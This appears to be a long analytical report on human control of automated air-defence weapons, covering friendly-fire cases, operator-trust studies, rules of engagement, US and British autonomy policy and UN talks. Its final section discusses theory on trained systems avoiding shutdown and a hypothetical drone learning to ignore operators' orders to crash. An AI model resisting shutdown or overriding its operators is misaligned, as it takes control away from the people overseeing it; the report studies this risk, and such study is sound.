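The last row is the most useful for judging how well a human check works, because it covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. After adjustment for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, cadets followed the bad advice less than half as often as the comparison group.

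Even so, an operator who accepted 8% of wrong recommendations would barely meet the 90% standard for SSDS's gun and would fall far short of the 99% standard for its missiles. The true share of uncorrected errors was probably higher, since the 8% excludes cadets who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice.

The cadets also paid more attention to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. This suggests that future officers adjust their trust when they are told how reliable a system is. Nobody gave the Patriot crews of 2003 that information, so the result gives some support to Hawley's complaint about training.

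Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI education may explain their better results, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The cadets were volunteers earning a small course bonus, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. They did not have to stand a long watch and had no reason to fear for their lives. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, so it cannot show how well the cadets would supervise a weapon in automatic mode.

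### Is human control only nominal?

Some researchers think that better training cannot restore the control operators have lost to automation. Bode and Watts (2021) examined 28 air-defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and argue that human control over individual shots has become meaningless in some situations, because the system works too fast and its task is too complex for the operator to weigh the decision. Each upgrade also automates a little more of the task, so operators now mainly watch weapons they once controlled.

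Because this happened gradually, armed forces came to treat passive supervision as normal without openly debating it. Bode and Watts worry that governments negotiating rules for autonomous weapons will accept the same weak supervision as sufficient. They also think it is unfair to blame operators for failures that designers and commanders made likely. The Army board came close to doing this when it recommended reprimanding Patriot's tactical director, as did Iranian officials when they attributed the loss of Flight 752 to the operator's errors.

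American air-defence systems are supposed to remain under "positive human control", but Hawley says that nobody has clearly defined the term and that officials may consider "a warm body at the system's control station" enough to satisfy it.

Bode and Watts propose three conditions for real control besides the ability to stop an attack. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the system's conclusion, for example by checking it against another source. Applying these conditions to the best-documented cases gives mixed results.

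| Case | Knew how the system could fail | Knew the situation | Could question the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No, training left out known errors | No, poor links to other units | Only with an IFF query, which got no reply |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Partly, the battalion had seen false tracks | No, the reports probably shared one error | Barely, the launch followed within seconds |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Partly, Aegis did not identify aircraft types | Correct altitude available but not used | Yes, for a few minutes |
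| Flight 752, 2020 | Apparently unaware of the wrong heading | No, as far as is known | Perhaps, the operator had 43 seconds |

The Tornado shootdown best supports Bode and Watts's argument, because the Patriot crew had almost nothing on which to base a refusal. The Vincennes crew had both the correct altitude and the time to read it, and there is no evidence that software chose the target in the loss of Flight 752. In the fourth case, a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that nobody knows how much control the operators had. The Flight 752 and Flight 17 cases therefore provide little evidence about automation.

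They also chose cases in which control had failed. Such cases can show how supervision fails but not how often it works. It did work in 2003, when a Patriot battery reportedly did not fire on the second F/A-18.

Defenders of human supervision can point to that battery, the Navy's team training and the results from West Point. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) sets out what better training would require. Hawley has argued that crews need to understand how the system reaches its conclusions, and that repeating drills does not teach this. Bode and Watts agree that rigorous training is necessary but call it "not a panacea".

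How much training can help depends largely on how long the crew has to decide, and sources disagree about this even for the Tornado. Hawley says the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds, while the British board says about a minute. The board's figure deserves more weight because the board investigated the accident, whereas Hawley mentions the shorter time in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. A trained crew with a working data link could have checked the track in a minute, but in less than ten seconds they could have done little more than accept or reject the label.

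Against the fastest threats, even a well-trained person does not have time to judge each shot. A crew can still decide when to turn automatic mode on and off and in which directions the weapon may fire. Bode and Watts reply that such limits can fail and that control at the moment of firing is decisive. They are right that a commander's earlier decision cannot protect a friendly aircraft that unexpectedly enters the danger area, but it can still prevent accidents such as the one in which Jarrett's Phalanx gun hit Missouri.

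The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Bode and Watts make. A crew with no time or no independent information has only nominal control over a single shot, even if they are given a button to press. Operators with a minute to spare and a second source of information can overrule the system, but not reliably enough to make up for a poor classifier.

### Distrusting a correct warning

Operators can also be wrong to overrule the machine. Hawley warns that operators who trust automation too little may interfere so much during a mass missile attack that the system cannot keep up.

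Laboratory studies have also found this tendency. In three experiments published in 2002, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked nearly 275 students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, with help from an automated aid or another person. The students tended to rely on their own judgement even when they would have done better to follow the aid.

Kahn and colleagues report that West Point cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds, about the same as the comparison group's 45.1%. If so, the cadets' education made them less gullible but no more willing to accept good advice. However, the figure is probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis contains 516 rounds, about as many as included any AI advice at all. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and about 44% of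 rounds included advice, which makes roughly 519.

The count of rejected correct advice seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start. A cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. About half of the 516 rounds should have contained correct advice, so the 229 recorded rejections would mean that cadets turned it down almost 90% of the time. That is hard to believe unless most of those cadets already agreed with the AI. The figures for wrong advice do not have this problem, because they count only cadets who changed their answer.

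Vincennes is also a poor example of operators distrusting a system, although researchers often use it as one. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. Aegis made no such identification, and the crew overlooked its correct data rather than rejecting it. Bode and Watts also present the case as one of too little trust, but they write that the ship's instruments correctly showed the airliner descending. The instruments showed it climbing.

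Whether an operator's veto does more good than harm depends on the mix of hostile and friendly tracks. The illustrative classifier from earlier catches 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 0.1% of friendly ones. Suppose its operator cancels 90% of the mistaken shots but also 10% of the correct ones.

| Situation | Mistaken shots prevented | Missiles wrongly let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missile and 4,000 friendly aircraft | 3.6 | 0.1 |
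| 100 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft | 0.09 | 9.9 |

In the first situation, the veto is worth having even if letting a missile through is 20 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. In the second, the same operator lets through about 110 missiles for every friendly aircraft saved. A commander would want this operator to approve each shot in the first situation and not to intervene in the second, but may have to choose the mode before knowing which kind of attack is coming.

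## Rules on self-defence, autonomy and override

Rules of engagement determine when a unit may fire in its own defence. Other policies govern how much of that decision a machine may make, and air-defence orders give people ways to stop a shot. These documents are good evidence of what armed forces require, but not of what crews do. After the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, for example, US Central Command found that soldiers had violated the procedure for obtaining launch status.

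### Hostile act and hostile intent

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff issue standing rules of engagement for American forces. Under the unclassified part of the 2005 edition, a unit commander always has the "inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit and other US forces nearby against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that senior authorities have designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them.

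Under the rules, "imminent" "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and people at any level may judge whether a threat is imminent from the facts they know at the time. The response must be necessary and proportionate, and the unit should give a warning if there is time. A warning is of little use in air defence, because a missile cannot respond to it and an airline crew may not hear it.

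Self-defence depends on what an object is doing, so a crew may fire at something it cannot identify, as long as it appears to be attacking. US forces may also fire on a force that a senior authority has declared hostile, but then they have to establish that the target belongs to that force.

The right to self-defence can allow a unit to fire under an otherwise restrictive order. Air-defence commanders limit firing by setting a weapons control status. Under "weapons free", units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at tracks they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

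| How the crew sees the track | Hold | Tight | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | No | No | No |
| Unidentified, no sign of attack | No | No | Yes |
| Hostile, but not attacking the unit | Only on order | Yes | Yes |
| Attacking the unit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row is the same for all three. If a crew mistakes an unidentified friendly aircraft for an attacker, the fourth row applies to it instead of the second, and even "hold" no longer protects it. This happened to the Tornado in 2003 when the Patriot's computer labelled it a missile, although the Patriot crew followed its rules.

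The standing rules require a judgement based on all the known facts, but the crew of an isolated battery may know little more than the label and the lack of an IFF reply. Commanders could define hostile intent more precisely, for instance by requiring a track to keep heading for the radar for a set number of seconds, if the unit has time to wait.

Such additions cannot, in principle, take away the right of self-defence, but commanders have come close to doing so. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force required its permission for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence, although the edition of the rules then in force protected that right in similar terms.

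### Duties towards civilians

The law of armed conflict still applies to firing in self-defence. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as violence against an adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its basic protections for civilians as customary law.

People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Defenders must also avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in densely populated areas.

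What is feasible depends on the time and information available. A crew with five seconds can do little to verify a target, but the people who chose the weapon's criteria, position and mode may have had months. Automation therefore makes these earlier decisions more important legally as well as technically. If a commander sets a gun to fire automatically at everything above a certain speed near an airport, nobody can make up for that choice during the engagement.

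Article 3 *bis* of the Convention on International Civil Aviation requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States adopted it in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The article preserves their rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, so a state that mistakes an airliner for an attacker can still try to invoke self-defence. It would then have to argue that the mistake was reasonable. Iran's case for Flight 752 would be weak on that point, because its officials had left the airspace open during an alert.

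The rule on excessive harm applies more directly to the people beneath an interception. In Bahrain, a commander would have had to weigh the expected injuries in Mahazza against the advantage of destroying the drone, if there was one. The law doesn't specify how much injury a given advantage can justify, so reasonable commanders could disagree. But they cannot make the comparison if they consider only whether the interceptor will hit its target.

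### Can an uncrewed vehicle defend itself?

A ship's crew can act in self-defence, but lawyers disagree about who has that right when an uncrewed boat or aircraft comes under attack. They disagree because they hold different views on where the right of unit self-defence comes from.

Some lawyers derive the right to defend an uncrewed boat from the state's right of self-defence under the UN Charter. They argue that the boat belongs to the state's armed forces, so an attack on it is a use of force against the state, which a commander may repel. This fits American practice well, because the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, and its standing rules allow forces to protect designated property.

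The International Court of Justice has set a higher threshold. Its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States distinguished armed attacks, which justify self-defence, from less serious uses of force. In 2003, in a case between Iran and the United States, the court did not rule out that mining a single military vessel could be enough to justify self-defence. That vessel was a crewed frigate, so the judgment does not settle whether sinking an empty boat would qualify as an armed attack.

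Others derive unit self-defence from each person's right to protect human life. On that view, nobody aboard an uncrewed vehicle needs defending, and killing someone to save it is hard to justify. It is easier to justify if the vehicle's loss would endanger people, for example because it is detecting missiles for a crewed ship nearby.

A third position treats the vehicle as a military unit in its own right, with a remote operator or commander who exercises its right of self-defence. The law of the sea complicates this position because it defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and its crew under military discipline. Supporters can reply that an officer and crew ashore satisfy the definition. Even if that reply fails, the vehicle would not automatically lose its right of self-defence, because warship status mainly determines immunities and rights at sea.

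If the vehicle counts as a unit, its operator may fire as soon as there is hostile intent. If only the state and nearby people have the right of self-defence, someone with authority must first decide that the vehicle, as property, is worth defending by force. A commander could decide this in advance, but the software would still be carrying out the commander's judgement and have no right of its own.

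Governments have often treated attacks on uncrewed vehicles as less serious than attacks on crewed ones. In 2016 a Chinese navy vessel seized an American underwater glider near the Philippines, and the United States got it back through diplomacy. When Iran's Revolutionary Guards began towing away an American sail drone in the Persian Gulf in 2022, the US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the drone without a shot being fired. In 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that about 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Retaliation is legally different from defending a drone during an attack, but both involve weighing lives against equipment.

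The firing threshold worked out earlier gives a similar answer. If losing the uncrewed vehicle is a tenth as bad as killing a friendly crew, the system should fire only when the probability that the track is hostile exceeds 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. With the illustrative classifier and the traffic over Iraq, a flagged track was only 20% likely to be hostile. Firing on every flagged track there to protect an empty vehicle would do far more harm than good.

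### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in January 2023, is an unusually detailed public policy. The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon is operator-supervised if operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

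A Patriot battery can meet more than one of these definitions, depending on its mode. The directive treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous for approval, so developers cannot avoid the stricter process by citing the semi-autonomous mode.

All these weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and it does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says the United States left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right level varies with the weapon, the time available and the surroundings. This flexibility makes sense for a policy that covers both a ship's gun and a long-range drone, but it also makes it hard to show that any particular arrangement breaks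 the rule.

Other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt for further input. Its controls must clearly show trained operators which actions they must take and which the system will take. Such a display could have helped the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, who reportedly ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that the system would then fire by itself.

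The directive also calls for realistic testing and for efforts to minimise failures. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not eliminating them by never firing, but it sets no number for those levels. The designers of the ship-defence system SSDS at least specified how many hours should pass between false shots, though the key figure is secret.

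#### The exemptions for defence

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The directive exempts several groups of weapons, including these two:

- **Defence of people.** Operator-supervised weapons may select and engage "materiel targets" to defend installations and vehicles with people in them against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks".
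- **Defence of uncrewed vehicles.** Operator-supervised weapons may select and engage materiel targets to defend deployed "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels".

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles does not require the attack to be urgent or overwhelming. As worded, the rules therefore set fewer conditions for a weapon that protects an empty boat than for one that protects a ship's crew. This may be an accident of drafting, but the difference in human stakes would suggest stricter conditions for the empty boat.

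The restriction to "materiel" also leaves people inside military equipment unprotected. The directive uses the definition in the Pentagon's dictionary, which covers military equipment in general and makes no exception for crewed equipment. A weapon that targets a fighter jet is therefore within the exemption, even though hitting the jet may kill the pilot. The restriction mainly rules out weapons that select individual people, such as soldiers on foot.

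The exemption waives only senior approval. The military still has to test these weapons, review their legality and certify that operators are trained to use them. Officials must document why a weapon qualifies, and commanders must get senior approval before using an exempt weapon for a purpose the exemption doesn't cover.

Whether a weapon is exempt from senior review depends on how the military intends to use it, not on how its software works. An upgrade to an exempt defensive weapon does not require senior review as long as the weapon's use stays within the exemption. Engineers could therefore replace fixed speed and heading limits with a trained classifier without losing the exemption. The new software would still have to pass testing, including the analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" required for all such weapons.

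In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the requirement for human judgement. The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense.

### The missing update and the Senate's proposals

President Trump ordered the Pentagon in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June 2026, so the deadline was 3 September. No update appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest published version, though the Pentagon could have issued a revision without releasing it.

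NSPM-11 does not itself change the exemptions for defensive weapons. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllable here means that people can monitor and correct a system. The White House also wants to ensure that no company can disable or substantially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, which would leave the decision to switch a system off to the chain of command alone.

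The wording of the update matters because officials already describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, and it explicitly provides for weapons that fire without further human input.

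*Defining Autonomy* calls for the update to cover targeting software as well as the weapon it directs. In air defence, the launcher that fires may be far from the computer that chose the target, and the exemption for defending people already extends to such networks. A review of the launcher alone could miss the part of the system most likely to cause a mistake.

Congress may write its own rules on autonomous weapons. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for them in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The framework would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that people can supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Weapons would also have to keep records of their target selection.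 *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a related provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

Of the proposals, a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses would do most for the study of defensive weapons. It could show how often crews stop a wrong engagement, which public records now rarely reveal. But the provisions bind the Pentagon only if they become law, and they would then need to be enforced. The Arms Control Association noted that the committee gave an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

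### Ways to stop a shot

The directive requires that operators be able to stop a supervised weapon, but the ways of stopping it vary widely in speed and in who can use them.

| Means of control | Who can use it | How quickly it works | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons control status | The area air-defence commander or a delegate, while lower commanders can usually only tighten it | Too slow for a single shot, so commanders set it beforehand | The unit follows its last orders or a planned fallback, and can still fire in self-defence |
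| Hold fire | The crew, its commander or higher headquarters | Seconds at the console, longer by radio | Only people at the weapon can use it |
| Cease fire | The same people | Prevents further shots but lets missiles in flight continue | Only people at the weapon can use it |
| Command by negation | A superior who is watching | As long as it takes to notice the mistake and reach the unit | The subordinate's decision stands |
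| Aborting a missile | The crew that controls its guidance | Seconds, and only before it no longer needs guidance | Works without headquarters, but not without the link to the missile |

Weapons control status is the only one of these rules that can restrict fire before anyone notices a mistake. A commander who expects friendly aircraft can order "tight" or "hold" while they return. However, the order has to reach every unit, and it does not protect an aircraft that the crew believes is attacking.

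Orders from headquarters to stop an engagement often arrive too late. If a supervisor needs five seconds to recognise a mistake and five more to radio the order, and the crew takes three seconds to act, 13 seconds pass. In that time, an interceptor averaging 1.2 km per second travels nearly 16 km, farther than the distance at which Vincennes hit the Iranian airliner. The supervisor can still prevent a second engagement.

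Even a person at the console may be too slow to stop a gun. Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second, so the four rounds that hit USS Missouri took about a twentieth of a second to fire. Nobody could have seen the mistake and stopped the burst in that time, so an override could have worked only before the chaff was launched.

A crew has more opportunity to abort a missile after launch if it depends on the launcher's radar. The crew can stop guiding it or, with some missiles, order it to destroy itself. Once a missile such as PAC-3 is homing with its own seeker, the crew may no longer be able to abort it.

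#### When silence permits a shot

Communications failures have opposite effects depending on whether a unit needs permission to fire. US air-defence doctrine distinguishes centralised control, in which higher headquarters authorises each engagement, from decentralised control, in which units engage on their own and headquarters steps in only to prevent a mistake or divide targets among them. The Navy's command by negation resembles decentralised control.

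If the link fails under centralised control, the unit cannot get permission to fire, so it should hold fire unless it has to defend itself. This risks letting a missile through. Under decentralised control, the unit can carry on firing and its superiors cannot stop it, which risks shooting down a friendly aircraft. Iran's procedure put the Tor-M1 crew under centralised control, but by Iran's account the launcher could still fire without permission.

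Engineers can make a launcher hold fire automatically after it loses contact, for example by requiring an electronic authorisation that expires after a minute. But an enemy could then disarm the battery by jamming its radio. Armed forces usually leave crews a right of self-defence for this reason, although an isolated crew was also acting in self-defence when it fired on the Tornado.

### British policy

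Britain also relies on a flexible standard. In a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It accepted that this involvement might mean setting a weapon's limits beforehand instead of supervising it in real time. Its example was defending a Royal Navy ship against hypersonic missiles, where the system might have to fire faster than a person could react.

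The two countries therefore treat the fastest defensive weapons in much the same way. However, the American directive specifies who must approve a weapon and which weapons are exempt, so outsiders can examine the exemptions. British ministers have declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, although a House of Lords committee recommended one in 2023, which makes it harder to tell which weapons British policy rules out.

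British forces' right of self-defence rests largely on ordinary criminal law, under which a person may use reasonable force against an imminent attack. This can justify firing to save a crew, but it offers little basis for killing someone to save an empty boat. British commanders would need authority from their rules of engagement to defend uncrewed vehicles by force.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The treaty's 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

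A clear majority of states supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of supporters midway through the conference.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes overnight cuts to the text. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the operative parts in square brackets to show that the wording was not agreed. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. both phrases were gone, reportedly because of Russian objections. The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

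Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, so the account of each country's motives is less certain than the changes in wording. Ziegler also describes the result as a minimal consensus. The general law of armed conflict still applies to defensive weapons, but no treaty specifically limits their autonomy.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not necessarily ban automated defensive ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose proposals have influenced the talks, has since 2021 called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably. It would permit others within limits on their targets, area and duration of use, if people can supervise them and intervene in time. A close-in gun on a warship far from other traffic could probably meet those limits. An automatic Patriot battery near a busy airport would be much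 less likely to, because the Red Cross also suggests confining such weapons to places without civilians.

### Should defensive weapons be exempt?

The first argument for exempting defensive weapons from senior review is that they may be needed urgently. A new type of missile or drone can appear during a war, and soldiers may die while three senior officials review the weapon meant to stop it. Pentagon leaders already think approvals take too long. In November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to speed up the purchase and fielding of counter-drone weapons, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

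Defensive weapons also have a narrower task and a longer history than most autonomous weapons. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who once authorised his platoon in Afghanistan to fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, wants people to keep making lethal decisions in ground combat. But he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse a sensor.

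The incidents weaken that distinction. The Tornado, the two airliners shot down by Iranian and American crews, and the F/A-18 shot down by Gettysburg were all in the air, and several were following planned routes. The air is less cluttered than a street, but a radar track contains little information about who is inside the aircraft. The structure of the airspace protects aircraft only if the unit on the ground knows it.

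Critics can also point to a tension in the exemption, which covers "time-critical" attacks because people may be too slow to respond, yet relies partly on a person's ability to intervene to keep the weapon safe. If an active protection system fires within a fraction of a second, a person cannot intervene in time to stop that shot. Defenders can reply that supervision covers the whole series of shots, so an operator who sees the system malfunction can switch it off. This is a fair answer for a gun firing at drones all night, but switching the gun off after it hits a friendly aircraft can only protect later ones.

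Senior review would not have prevented every known accident. On Vincennes, a person fired after misreading the situation, and reviewing the weapon's design could not have corrected the altitude reports. The Patriot case better supports the critics' argument. Under the current directive, senior officials reviewing a weapon must verify that its design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". Army tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, and officials required to verify this might have insisted on a repair or a warning to crews. They might also have approved the system anyway because of the missile threat.

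Without senior review, more depends on ordinary testing and oversight, which are uneven. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of 10 officials, each working on a Pentagon AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The principles are guidance, some projects were at an early stage, and ten responses are too few to represent the more than 300 projects. The survey also covered development teams, not weapon crews. Still, it gives reason to doubt that testing and oversight will always catch what a senior review would have caught.

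The exemption is easiest to justify for weapons that protect people from missiles, because delay can kill people and a mistaken shot usually hits nothing of value. The case is much weaker for uncrewed vehicles, since the military could accept losing some of them while officials complete a review. The Pentagon could also make either exemption conditional on performance, for example by requiring a new review whenever a weapon engages a friendly or civilian aircraft, or when commanders move it into busier airspace than it was tested in.

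## The theory of self-preservation in trained systems

Trained software that replaces a defensive weapon's fixed limits could protect itself even against its own operators. None of the incidents described so far involved this kind of failure. The reasons for expecting it are arguments and mathematical models, whose assumptions fit some weapons much better than others.

### Written rules and trained behaviour

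Patriot's criteria for identifying a missile dealt only with radar tracks, and firing on the Tornado did not change them. If someone had switched the battery off during the engagement, the software could not have treated that as an attack, because no rule listed loss of power as a threat. A system with written rules can fail in cases its designers did not foresee, but it cannot acquire a new goal unless someone writes one in.

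In reinforcement learning, the system, usually a neural network, tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward. After each batch of attempts, the training program adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Designers choose the reward and the training situations, but nobody writes the policy, the learned rule that turns each situation into an action.

Many policies can earn the same reward. Suppose engineers train a defensive drone in a simulator where everything that flies straight at it is an enemy missile. A policy of shooting down enemy missiles and a policy of shooting down anything that approaches score equally well. The two policies differ only when something else approaches, such as a friendly helicopter coming to recover the drone. Whether the drone shoots at the helicopter depends on generalization, the extension of learned behaviour to situations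 that were not in the training.

This risk arises mainly in policies that choose actions and earn rewards for what happens afterwards. A network that only labels recorded radar tracks carries much less of it. Such a network can mistake a jet for a missile, as Patriot did, but its own survival never affected its training score.

### Survival as a means to other goals

A machine may have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody rewards survival. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it cannot play while it is off. He had made the same argument in a 2008 talk, which followed one by Ron Arkin on the ethics of military robots. Arkin had suggested that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot would resist being turned off unless its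 designers were very careful (Self-Aware Systems, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, 2009).

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts this argument in mathematical form. Its model is a Markov decision process, a set of states with actions that move an agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

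Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of three states: switched off, guarding a harbour, or guarding an airfield. If only the long-run average reward counts, the optimal policy goes to the state with the highest reward. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. With 1,000 such states, shutdown would get the highest reward in only one assignment in 1,000.

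The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of another lasting state turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's usual score.

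Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which they measure by averaging the best achievable reward over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2. A state that offers a choice between staying and one permanent alternative has a power of 2/3.

A weapon may not meet the assumptions behind these theorems. The theorems describe optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, but trained policies are rarely optimal and a radar shows only part of what is happening. The result about shutdown also depends on rewards far in the future. If only the next step counts, staying on has no special value. A gun controller trained on separate ten-second engagements is close to that case, while a drone trained on month-long patrols is closer to the case the theorem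 describes.

The word "most" also needs care, because it counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, and designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but think it may be hard to specify a reward that avoids harmful power-seeking. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, notes that the theorems describe tendencies across many goals, not facts about any particular agent.

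Later work tried to connect the theory to trained systems. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended it from optimal to learned policies. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar considered an agent that learns one of the many goals compatible with its training, and argued that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to the drone example, where more than one policy was compatible with training. But Turner has also argued that trained policies do not generally optimise reward. If so, a proof about optimal policies is a reason to test a trained weapon for shutdown avoidance, but it cannot be used to calculate how likely the weapon is to avoid shutdown.

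### Survival as part of the reward

Designers may also reward survival to avoid losing expensive equipment. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft earns 10 points for completing a mission and loses 50 if the enemy destroys it. If it completes the mission whether or not it is destroyed, flying has a positive expected score only when the risk of loss is below 20%. A commander might accept a 40% risk to protect a crewed ship, but the trained policy would favour turning back. The designers set the penalty to discourage reckless flying, but it also fixed the mission's value relative to the aircraft's.

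The penalty could also affect how the aircraft responds to orders from its own side. Suppose operators sometimes order a damaged aircraft to crash into the sea, away from people. If the reward penalises every loss equally, an aircraft that obeys loses 50 points. In a simulator where the aircraft can ignore such orders, training will favour ignoring them. If the simulator never includes these orders, the designers have no direct evidence of how the aircraft will respond to one.

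Agents that have to survive can develop strategies that nobody programmed. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes simulated agents trained to search for food and stay alive in randomly generated arenas. The agents learned to explore systematically, remember where food was, and plan ahead. The researchers needed analysis methods borrowed from neuroscience to detect this, so designers who see only an agent's score may know little about what it has learned. These agents had no operator, so the experiment did not test whether they would resist one.

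### How unrewarded behaviour spreads

Training can also strengthen behaviour that is not specified in the reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues in December 2026, provides a mathematical framework for this process. Its Trait Selection Decomposition measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what will earn reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier, simpler model, led to the same hypothesis.

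Staying in operation is useful in many environments too, so a weapon trained on many kinds of mission might be more likely to learn self-preservation than one trained on a single task. This extends the framework's reasoning from reward-seeking to survival, and the two may not generalize in the same way.

A related formula shows how the spread works. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it from the mathematics of training and found that it matched the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For behaviour that can be scored from the system's outputs, it reduces to

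ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

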